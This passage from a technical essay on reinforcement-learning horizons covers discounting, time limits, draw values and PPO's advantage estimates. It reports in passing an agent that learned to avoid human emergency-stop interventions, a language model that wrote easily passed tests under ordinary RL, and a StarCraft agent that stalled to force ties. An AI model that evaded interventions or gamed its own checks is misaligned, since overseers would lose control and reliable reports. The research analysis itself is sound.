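Without discounting, the castle earns back its cost in 90 turns, so it is a good investment with 200 turns left. At γ = 0.99, it is a good investment with 1,000 turns left, but with 200 left its discounted return is slightly less than its cost. At γ = 0.98, its discounted return never reaches its cost, however long the game. In an endless game, the castle is a good investment only if the effective horizon exceeds 90 turns.

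A known time limit gives an agent a reason to change strategy as the game goes on. In a 1,000-turn game without discounting, the agent should capture a castle at turn 100 but ignore one at turn 950. Discounting gives it no such reason, because a reward 50 turns away has the same relative weight at every point in the game. A known deadline can therefore teach an agent to invest first and attack later, while a lower γ makes it equally reluctant to invest throughout.

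### Termination and truncation

Some episodes end under the rules of the game, such as when a general is captured or the final whistle blows in a football match. Others end only because the experimenters stop each episode after a certain number of steps, often to give the agent more varied experience. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call the first kind termination and the second truncation in *Gymnasium*, a widely used software library for training environments.

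The difference matters because many algorithms learn by bootstrapping. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current state's value towards a target *y*:

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation}\end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step and V̂(*s′*) is the agent's estimate of the value of the next state. After a termination the agent can earn nothing more, so future reward counts as zero. After a truncation the game could have continued, so V̂(*s′*) replaces the rewards the agent didn't get to collect.

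Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car race. If the race ends after the last lap, a driver loses nothing by crossing the line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, but if the race continues and the experimenters only stop recording there, the driver should keep the car under control. In a strategy game, the equivalent of crossing the line at that speed is leaving one's base undefended for a final assault.

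### The error from a false ending

The castle also shows what happens when an algorithm treats a time limit as a termination. Suppose that the game has no real end, γ is 0.99 and the agent cannot see the clock. The castle's production is worth 50. Now the experimenters stop every episode after 200 steps. In 199 of 200 steps the target is 0.5 + 0.99V̂, and in the last it is only 0.5. The estimate settles at

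$$\hat V=\frac{0.5}{1-0.99\times\frac{199}{200}}\approx 33.4$$

which is below the castle's cost of 45, so the agent learns to leave it alone.

| Time limit (steps) | Effective horizon after the error (steps) | Estimated value of the castle's production |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 45.5 |
| 200 | 67 | 33.4 |
| 50 | 34 | 16.8 |

The mistake works like an additional 1 in 200 chance that the game ends after each step. It shortens the effective horizon without changing γ, so an experimenter who checked only the settings would not notice it. If future rewards are negative, the error has the opposite sign and makes being cut off look better than it is.

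*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on simulated robots. A one-legged hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps. Agents that treated the limit as a termination did much worse over long runs. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated animals that often lasted until the limit.

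Another remedy is to let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends them until the discounted rewards beyond the cut-off are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards still missing after *k* extra steps add up to at most 100 × 0.99^k. Reducing this limit to 1 takes 459 extra steps.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could end an episode with an emergency stop. When the algorithm treated the stop as a termination, the agent lost all later rewards, so it learned to avoid interventions even though they carried no explicit penalty, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore switched to treating the stop as a truncation.

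By 2026 the distinction was routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience, and the software library *rl-triton* (2026) builds it into its calculations.

### Playing without a clock

When a time limit is part of the game's rules, treating it as a termination is correct, but the agent also needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, even when they call for different actions.

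Pardo and colleagues isolate the problem in a task they call Last Moment. An agent starts in a safe place, where it earns nothing, and can jump once. Jumping earns 1, but the agent then loses 1 in every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping in the last step returns 1 and jumping in the first returns −8. An agent that sees the clock can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, while one that doesn't see it does best by never jumping.

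A small gridworld from the same paper shows how the treatment of time can change an agent's goal. One corner gave 50 points and the opposite corner gave 20. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and every episode stopped after three steps.

| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Termination, clock visible | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Termination, no clock | Always head for the nearest goal, even when it is out of reach |
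| Truncation with bootstrapping | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

The third agent trained in episodes of at most three steps, but it learned the strategy that is best when time is unlimited. Short training episodes therefore don't have to produce short-sighted agents.

The time remaining also determines how much risk is worth taking. In another of the paper's tasks, a car stuck in a queue tries to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of causing a crash, and presumably leaves it in place the other 10% of the time. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is clearly better. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. Agents with a clock learned to adjust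 their risks to the time left. Agents without one settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that differed from run to run.

Adding the remaining time to the agent's input also improved results in many of the 19 robot control tasks that Pardo and colleagues tested, particularly without discounting. But agents without this input often performed fairly well. This may be because the time limit was so long that they rarely reached it, or because they could infer the time from something they observed, such as how far they had travelled. In a strategy game, the size of the armies could give a similar clue.

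### What a draw is worth

A time limit often produces a draw, and the designers have to decide what a draw is worth. Suppose that a win brings +1, a loss −1 and a draw *D*, without discounting. A player who wins with probability *p* by fighting gets 2*p* − 1 on average. If it can force a draw by stalling, it should do so whenever

$$p<\frac{1+D}{2}$$

If the value of a draw, *D*, is 0, a player with less than a 50% chance of winning should stall. At *D* = −0.5, stalling is better only when the chance of winning is below 25%, and at *D* = −1 it is never better.

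Penalising draws can also make agents gamble. In the next example, a cautious strategy wins 10% of games and draws the rest, while an all-out attack wins 30% and loses the rest.

| Value of a draw | Cautious strategy | All-out attack | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | Cautious |
| −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | Cautious |
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.40 | Attack |

The better policy changes from the cautious strategy to the attack when the value of a draw falls below about −0.56, even though the attack loses 70% of its games and the cautious strategy would have avoided all of those losses.

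The full-game experiments in *StarCraft II* produced a clear case of stalling. Agents played against the easiest built-in opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. None of the agents learned to win, but the most successful one learned to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of attack range, which made it hard for the opponent to finish the game in time. Because this agent had almost no chance of winning, a tie was the best result it could expect.

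Designers who want agents to fight usually penalize draws. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle in a ring. A win was worth 1,000 points, and a loss or a draw was worth −1,000. Agents learned to charge, to knock opponents over with their heads and to step aside at the edge of the ring. *CompetEvo* (2024) used ±2,000 for wins and losses and −1,000 for draws, so its agents should prefer a certain draw only if their chance of winning is below 25%. Its designers feared that agents might not learn to be aggressive without the penalty. Neither paper compared different values for a draw, so they don't show how much of the aggression came from the penalty.

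Even with the harsher penalty, between 8% and 29% of bouts between differently trained wrestlers had no winner, judging by the win rates that Bansal and colleagues report. Discounting may have contributed. At their γ of 0.995, postponing a penalty by 138 steps halves its weight, so a wrestler who expects to lose still gains by holding out until the limit.

A draw worth 0 doesn't always lead to stalling either. *GameSmith* (2026) trained language models by self-play on computer-generated games, and the share of draws stayed between 3% and 15% throughout training. The paper contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where two good players always draw and self-play eventually has nothing left to learn from. Penalizing draws in tic-tac-toe would not produce a winner, because a draw is the correct result.

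A player can also win by stalling. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent, DeepNash, that had a small probability of making bad moves, so an opponent could make harmless moves until DeepNash made a mistake. Further training that removed very unlikely moves reduced this weakness. DeepNash's input also included how close the game was to a draw for lack of attacks, and the designers altered this information in test games to make the agent pursue a win more actively.

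### Delaying a decision without end

Without a time limit, agents may never finish a game. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) studies a game with two reward spots of unequal value. If both agents go to the same spot, neither gets anything. The fair solution is to take turns at the better spot over many rounds.

In one version, each agent chose a spot at the start of the round and could not change it. In the other, agents could change direction on the way, and they learned to keep switching. Rounds grew longer until the researchers had to impose a limit. They gave both agents 0 when a round reached the limit and wrote that they were unsure of the consequences. The endless switching did not occur when agents valued their own reward less if it was lower than the other agent's.

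One explanation is that each agent gained by waiting for the other to settle for the lesser reward. With a longer horizon, an agent loses less by waiting. This fits another of the researchers' observations, that turn-taking disappeared completely from this version when they raised γ to 0.99. In the version with fixed choices, agents took turns reliably only when γ was above 0.995, learning was slow, and training lasted more than 100,000 rounds. The longer horizon may have helped there because it gave weight to the next round rather than to further delay in the current one. The researchers describe some of these results as preliminary.

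### The last round

A known final round can undermine cooperation in games where the threat of retaliation sustains it. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both players should defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two perfectly rational players would therefore defect in every round and get 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would get by always cooperating.

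Learning agents don't reason backwards from the end, so they would have to learn to defect earlier one round at a time. Suppose an agent that first defects in round ten starts defecting in round nine instead. If its partner would have cooperated to the end but now retaliates, the agent's last two payoffs change from 3 and 4 to 4 and 1, a loss of 2. If the partner would have defected in round ten anyway, they change from 3 and 1 to 4 and 1, a gain of 1. Defecting earlier therefore raises the agent's expected payoff only when more than two-thirds of partners defect in the last round. Cooperation could survive for a long time in the early rounds while it breaks down at the end.

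In 1986, Selten and Stoecker reported that students who played many ten-round games learned to cooperate until shortly before the end, and that they began to defect earlier as they gained experience. The evidence that reinforcement learners do the same is less direct. Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agents learned to jump in the last possible step, and their hopper threw itself forward just before the time limit, when falling over could no longer reduce its reward. These agents clearly exploited the absence of later consequences, but they had no partner. The papers on the multi-agent experiments described so far do not report defection by the number of rounds remaining. Independent learners also often defect from the beginning, so they have no cooperation to break down near the end.

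When a game ends at random, agents can't plan around a known last round. If the game continues with a probability of 90% after each round, it also lasts ten rounds on average, but the expected number of rounds still to come is the same in every round. The threat of permanent retaliation then deters defection throughout the game, since 90% is well above the threshold of one-third for these payoffs.

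| Ending | Does the agent know the round? | Can retaliation sustain cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly ten rounds | Yes | Not in theory, because it unravels from the end |
| After exactly ten rounds | No | Yes, the ending looks like a 10% risk in each round |
| 10% chance after each round | Makes no difference | Yes |

Hiding the time remaining from agents may therefore protect cooperation, but it also prevents them from timing their investments. A random ending avoids this conflict because there is no fixed deadline. If a Generals.io match ended at random after 730 turns on average, a castle would be an equally good investment at any point.

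A known ending discourages one kind of attack and encourages another. In Gathering, an attacker gives up apples now to have more later, so attacking stops being worthwhile shortly before the end. Betrayal brings an immediate gain, so it becomes worthwhile at that point. A fixed ending therefore produces early aggression only if players who expect betrayal at the end betray earlier and earlier, back to the opening.

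### Phases without conflict

Designers can also protect investment by making attacks impossible for a while. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019), the seekers could not move and no agent earned reward during the first 40% of each 240-step episode. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, the hiders started locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move.

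A preparation phase removes the danger of building a castle, because the opponent cannot attack before the castle is finished. But the agent still has to value the later reward. The phase lasts 96 steps. Viewed from the first step, a reward that arrives right after the phase keeps 83% of its weight at γ = 0.998, 38% at γ = 0.99 and almost none at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore have little reason to build anything at the start, even in complete safety.

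### Lengthening episodes during training

Long episodes are hard for agents early in training, which may spend most of their time in hopeless positions. Designers therefore sometimes start with short episodes and lengthen them as the agent improves. The Generals.io curriculum did this indirectly, by starting the generals close together in early training and farther apart later.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents that solve tasks over many turns, such as searching the web. It starts with a low limit on the number of turns and raises it in stages. Agents with a high limit from the start did better early in training, but their performance then collapsed, while agents with a permanently low limit stopped improving. Raising the limit in stages avoided both problems. These agents had no rivals, so the result is about learning to use longer episodes, not about when to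 attack.

In a competitive game, the early stages could teach habits that later have to be unlearned. If episodes in the first stage last 60 turns, no castle produces as many armies as it took to capture, and an agent that treats the limit as a real ending correctly learns to ignore castles and perhaps to rush. Bootstrapping can correct this only if the agent accurately estimates the value of later positions, which it never reaches. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions for this reason. In Generals.io, some short episodes could begin with a player who already owns a castle, so that the agent learns what owning one is worth before it has to spend armies capturing one.

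## Horizons inside the learning algorithm

An agent can act short-sightedly even when its objective counts every reward equally, because its training algorithm may credit an action only with the rewards that soon follow it. In the orchard example, an algorithm that credited each action only with rewards from the next five steps learned to gather, although raiding was better. PPO, which trained OpenAI Five and both Generals.io agents, has a similar but softer limit.

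### How PPO judges an action

PPO repeats one cycle, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out. Several copies of the current policy each play for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than an episode lasts. This stretch of play is a rollout. A value function V̂ estimates the return that the agent can expect from each state, and the algorithm compares each estimate with what happened one step later:

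$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is positive if the step went better than the estimate implied. For example, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a move that brings no reward but raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.25 gives an error of +0.15 at γ = 1.

Some consequences take longer to appear, so the algorithm adds the errors from later steps with shrinking weights:

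$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here *T* is the end of the rollout and λ is a number from 0 to 1. The result estimates the action's advantage, or how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method, called generalized advantage estimation. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It typically removes any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. Then it plays a new rollout.

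At λ = 0, only the first error counts. At λ = 1, the estimates in between cancel out, leaving the observed rewards plus one estimate at the end of the rollout. A low λ therefore relies more on the value function, while a high λ makes the result depend more on luck in individual games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.95 as a common starting point. With γ = 0.99, observed errors then count over about 17 steps, although the effective horizon is 100 steps.

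### Ten turns of evidence in a 730-turn game

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* trained its agent with γ = 1, λ = 0.9 and rollouts of 512 turns. Rewards were not discounted, but an error l turns after a move was weighted by 0.9^l. These weights add up to only 10, which gives an effective horizon of about ten turns. An error 22 turns after the move had about a tenth of the full weight, and one 90 turns after it had less than a ten-thousandth. Later events affected the update for that move mainly through the value estimate.

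For example, a castle takes about 90 turns to replace the units lost in capturing it. Suppose the capture raises the expected result from 0 to 0.10, but the value function so far only compares armies. Its estimate wrongly drops to −0.15 after the capture, then climbs steadily to 0.10 over the next 90 turns as the castle produces units.

| λ | Error at the capture | Weighted later errors | Estimated advantage |
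|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.025 | −0.125 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.052 | −0.098 |
| 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.164 | +0.014 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

At λ = 0.9, PPO would make the capture less likely, although γ is 1 and the capture helps the agent win. An accurate value function would rise to 0.10 immediately, so later errors would average zero and the estimated advantage would be 0.10 at every λ.

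The agent has to learn what a castle is worth before it can learn to capture one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a common way to train the value function, by moving each estimate towards the old estimate plus the advantage. At λ = 0.9, each round of training then carries information about a distant result back roughly ten turns. Repeated rounds can carry it back any distance, though slowly, and the Generals.io agent trained for tens of thousands of rounds. The agent's strength suggests that its value function learned to recognise distant benefits, although none of the ablations in the Generals.io paper varied λ.

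Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 distorts learning only if the value estimate is wrong, while γ below 1 distorts it even if the estimate is perfect, provided that the designer cares about undiscounted reward. A low λ can delay the discovery of a build-up strategy, while a low γ can make that strategy suboptimal under the discounted objective.

### Why designers train with a lower γ than they care about

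Giving more weight to distant rewards makes the return noisier. If chance adds an independent fluctuation of the same size to every reward, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²) times the variance of one reward, or about 50 times at γ = 0.99 and 500 times at γ = 0.999. The algorithm therefore needs about ten times as many games at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.99 to detect the same small improvement.

In their 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues used γ only to reduce this noise. They wanted to maximize the total undiscounted reward that a simulated two-legged robot earned for walking, over episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Yet they got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, an effective horizon of 100 to 200 steps. Discounting suits walking because a bad step soon leads to a fall.

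A shorter horizon can also reduce the harm from errors in an agent's model of its environment. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) used separate discount factors (γ) for planning and scoring. The planner estimated a model of a small random problem from 5 to 50 short trajectories and found the best policy for that model, which was then scored at γ = 0.99. With little data, planning at a lower γ gave better scores, and the best planning γ rose with the amount of data.

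They explain this as a form of overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy is simply to take the largest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts will happen next. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, so errors in the model have more ways to mislead the planner. With ten states and two actions, the count goes from one policy to at least 256. With high probability, the loss from planning is at most

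$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{score}}-H_{\text{plan}})+K\,\frac{H_{\text{plan}}^{2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the two *H* are effective horizons, *R*_max is the largest reward, *n* is the number of samples per state and action, and *K* depends on the size of the problem and grows slowly with the number of policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring the future and the second is the cost of trusting a poor model. If *K* stayed the same, doubling the planning horizon would take 16 times as much data to keep the second term level. This is a worst-case bound, so actual losses may be much smaller.

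Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in algorithms that learn by bootstrapping. For the simplest one, lowering γ has exactly the same effect as leaving it unchanged, penalising the square of every value estimate, and rescaling the rewards and learning rate. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate, making rewards 10% larger and making the learning rate 9% smaller. In small grid worlds, lowering γ helped most when data was scarce and visits were spread evenly over the states.

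A lower γ suppresses real delayed benefits along with the noise. If a designer who cares only about the win rate chose γ = 0.99 to steady the training, the agent in the earlier example would learn to rush, although the build-up wins more games. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) shows that, even with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on the structure of a problem's rewards and transitions. The loss is probably among the largest in games with slow investments.

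The benefit of a short horizon shrinks as data accumulates, so it makes sense to start with a short horizon and lengthen it, as in OpenAI Five's training. In self-play, though, older experience is a poorer guide because the opponents keep changing, so a short horizon may stay useful for longer than in a fixed problem.

### Turns and tokens

With language models, it is less clear what counts as a step. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a single move in a game may follow hundreds of tokens of reasoning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a setup for single answers in which γ = 1 and the reward comes only after the last token. Each temporal-difference error before the last is then the change in the value estimate from one token to the next.

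In a game of ten turns with 200 tokens each, the opening move comes 1,800 tokens before the result. If a discount factor of γ = 0.99 applies to every token, the result has about one seventy-millionth of its full weight at that move. If it applies to every turn instead, the result keeps 91% of its weight. Per-token discounting also encourages a player to think less when it expects to win and to write more when it expects to lose.

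*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and gives all of a player's turns the same credit. That credit is the final result minus a running average of results for that role in that game, so players get no credit for the advantage of moving first. The horizon covers the whole game, but a blunder in a won game gets as much credit as the winning move.

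*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that choose actions from images, in tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It estimates advantages first for whole turns and then for the tokens within each turn, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't shorten the horizon over the game. Neither project's tasks offer a choice between an early attack and a build-up, so the effect on that choice remains untested.

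### Agents that discount differently

In *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, Martin and Jhala (2022) trained PPO agents with three discount functions in a capture-the-flag game built on microRTS. Each side controlled up to five workers on a nine-by-nine map and had 2,000 steps to carry a flag home. Returning the flag earned 100 points, and winning earned another 100. Attacking the flag's holder earned 1, holding the flag earned 0.1, and the penalty for a loss or a draw was 100.

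The weights in the table are for γ = 0.99, taking the hyperbolic function in its simplest form.

| Discount function | Weight after *i* steps | Weight after 10 steps | Attacks | Times the agent grabbed the flag | Time holding the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^i | 0.90 | 32.7 | 8.0 | 545 |
| "Exponential" | e^(−γi) | 0.00005 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 251 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+γi) | 0.09 | 22.7 | 2.8 | 210 |

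The geometric agents attacked most and returned the flag least. They often grabbed the flag and formed a blockade around the worker carrying it. Martin and Jhala call this impulsive, but by their formulas the geometric agents were the most patient of the three over delays of up to about 640 steps. On that reading, the result resembles Gathering, where a longer horizon was also associated with more attacks.

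The comparison is weak evidence for either reading. The number of attacks varied by about ten within each group. The "exponential" agents should also have given almost no weight to the reward for returning the flag, since their discounting shrinks 100 points to less than 1 within five steps. Yet they returned it more often than the geometric agents, so the program may not have matched the printed formulas.

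Hyperbolic discounting can itself cause early attacks, because an agent's preferences may reverse as an opportunity approaches. For example, an agent may weight a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1+*t*) and choose between an attack that yields 1 after one step and a build-up that yields 3 after ten. Fifty steps before the choice, the attack is worth 0.019 and the build-up 0.049, so the agent plans to build up. When it has to choose, the attack is worth 0.50 and the build-up 0.27, so it attacks instead. A constant γ never causes such a reversal. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related case, in which γ changes over time, as a game that the agent plays against its later selves.

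*Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) proposes teams in which each member draws its own discount factor γ at the start of an episode, so that some look far ahead and others hardly at all. If γ were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the team's average weight on a reward *t* steps away would be exactly 1/(1+*t*), which is a hyperbolic discount curve. Ali expects such a team to cope better when the chance of the game ending at each step is unknown. The abstract describes a research plan and reports no multi-agent results.

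Mixed horizons could also make teammates with identical rewards disagree about when to attack. In the same example, a player with γ = 0.998 prefers the rush and one with γ = 0.999 prefers the build-up. With both on one team, the game would no longer be fully cooperative.

*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2019) describes DeepMind's agents for capture the flag in the video game Quake III. Each agent's memory worked on two timescales, with one part updating at every step and another only once every several steps. This helped the agent keep track of longer stretches of play, but both parts were trained on the same objective, so the slower one gave later rewards no extra weight.

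### Selection as an outer horizon

The Quake agents had a second pair of horizons, which, unlike the first, concerned reward. Each agent learned from its own rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Population-based training judged agents by who won matches and repeatedly replaced weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones, including the sizes of their event rewards. An agent could therefore learn from rewards a few seconds away while selection favoured agents that won the whole match.

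Selection of this kind can make agents act more far-sightedly than their own discount factor would make them. At γ = 0.9, learning discourages the attack in the apple example because each attack's net gain of 1.5 apples comes too late. But an agent that attacked a peaceful rival 20 times in a 1,000-step episode would collect 130 apples instead of 100. If designers copy the agents that collect the most apples, attacking becomes more common.

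The period over which the harvest is counted acts as a second horizon. An attacker needs 20 steps to recover its losses, so a shorter period would favour peaceful agents. Between rounds of selection, ordinary learning pushes the copies back towards peace, and the outcome depends on whether selection or learning is stronger.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated the effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They gave agents with γ = 0 a dilemma in which cooperating lowered the current reward and raised the next one, so each agent was in effect playing against its own later self. An agent that maximizes only the current reward should always defect, but when the researchers added population-based training, agents in some settings learned to cooperate. The researchers counteracted this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they no longer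 inherited the consequences of their own actions.

Selection has no fixed effect on aggression, because the far-sighted choice was cooperation in that experiment and would be attack in the apple example. Designers often apply a mild form of selection when they train several agents and keep the one with the highest win rate. This selects for performance over the whole game, whatever γ they used.

Some researchers shorten the horizon as a safeguard. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future, so later results don't affect the update. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. However, an agent trained with MONA cannot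 learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. The experiments had no rival agents, so they don't show that short optimisation horizons prevent attacks. Selection among agents trained this way could also bring back a longer horizon.

### What else changes with γ

An experimenter who trains agents at several values of γ and compares their attacks changes more than the incentive to attack.

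| What changes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Size of returns | One point per step is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999 | Multiply rewards by 1−γ |
| Reach of observed errors | At λ = 0.95, from 7 to 17 steps as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | Lower λ to 0.86 at γ = 0.99 |
| Speed of learning | Ten times the variance at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.99 | Train until behaviour stops changing, with several runs per setting |
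| Accuracy of value estimates | Estimates depend on events further away | Compare estimates with the returns that follow |
| Opponents | In self-play, the rival's γ changes too | Train against the same fixed opponents |

The size of returns matters because other parts of the training objective don't grow with it. For example, PPO usually includes a bonus for random play, and a tenfold rise in returns can make that bonus relatively weaker. The agent then explores less, which could change how often it attacks even if the value of attacking stays the same.

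It also helps to score all agents by the same measure, as Jiang and colleagues did, because returns discounted at different rates are not directly comparable. Varying the amount of training gives a further check. A short horizon becomes less useful as protection against noise as data accumulates, while an incentive to attack remains. If agents with a low γ still rush after ten times as much training, noise is an unlikely explanation. The exact penalty that Amit and colleagues derived would not work as a control, because it fully reproduces the effect of lowering γ.

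A cleaner test would change the objective and leave the algorithm unchanged. Schulman and colleagues note that a discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which the reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ^t. An experimenter could therefore keep the algorithm's own discount factor at 1 and multiply the reward at each step by γ^t.

| Rewards | γ in the algorithm | Difference from the first row |
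|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | – |
| Multiplied by 0.99^t | 1 | Objective only |
| Full size | 0.99 | Objective and algorithm |

If agents attack early in both the second and third rows, the incentive is enough to explain it. If they do so only in the third, the cause is probably how the algorithm learns. The agent needs to observe the clock, and rewards late in the game become so small that it may never learn to play that part well. Weak late play would make an early finish more attractive, so the experimenter should also test how well the agents play when started from late positions.
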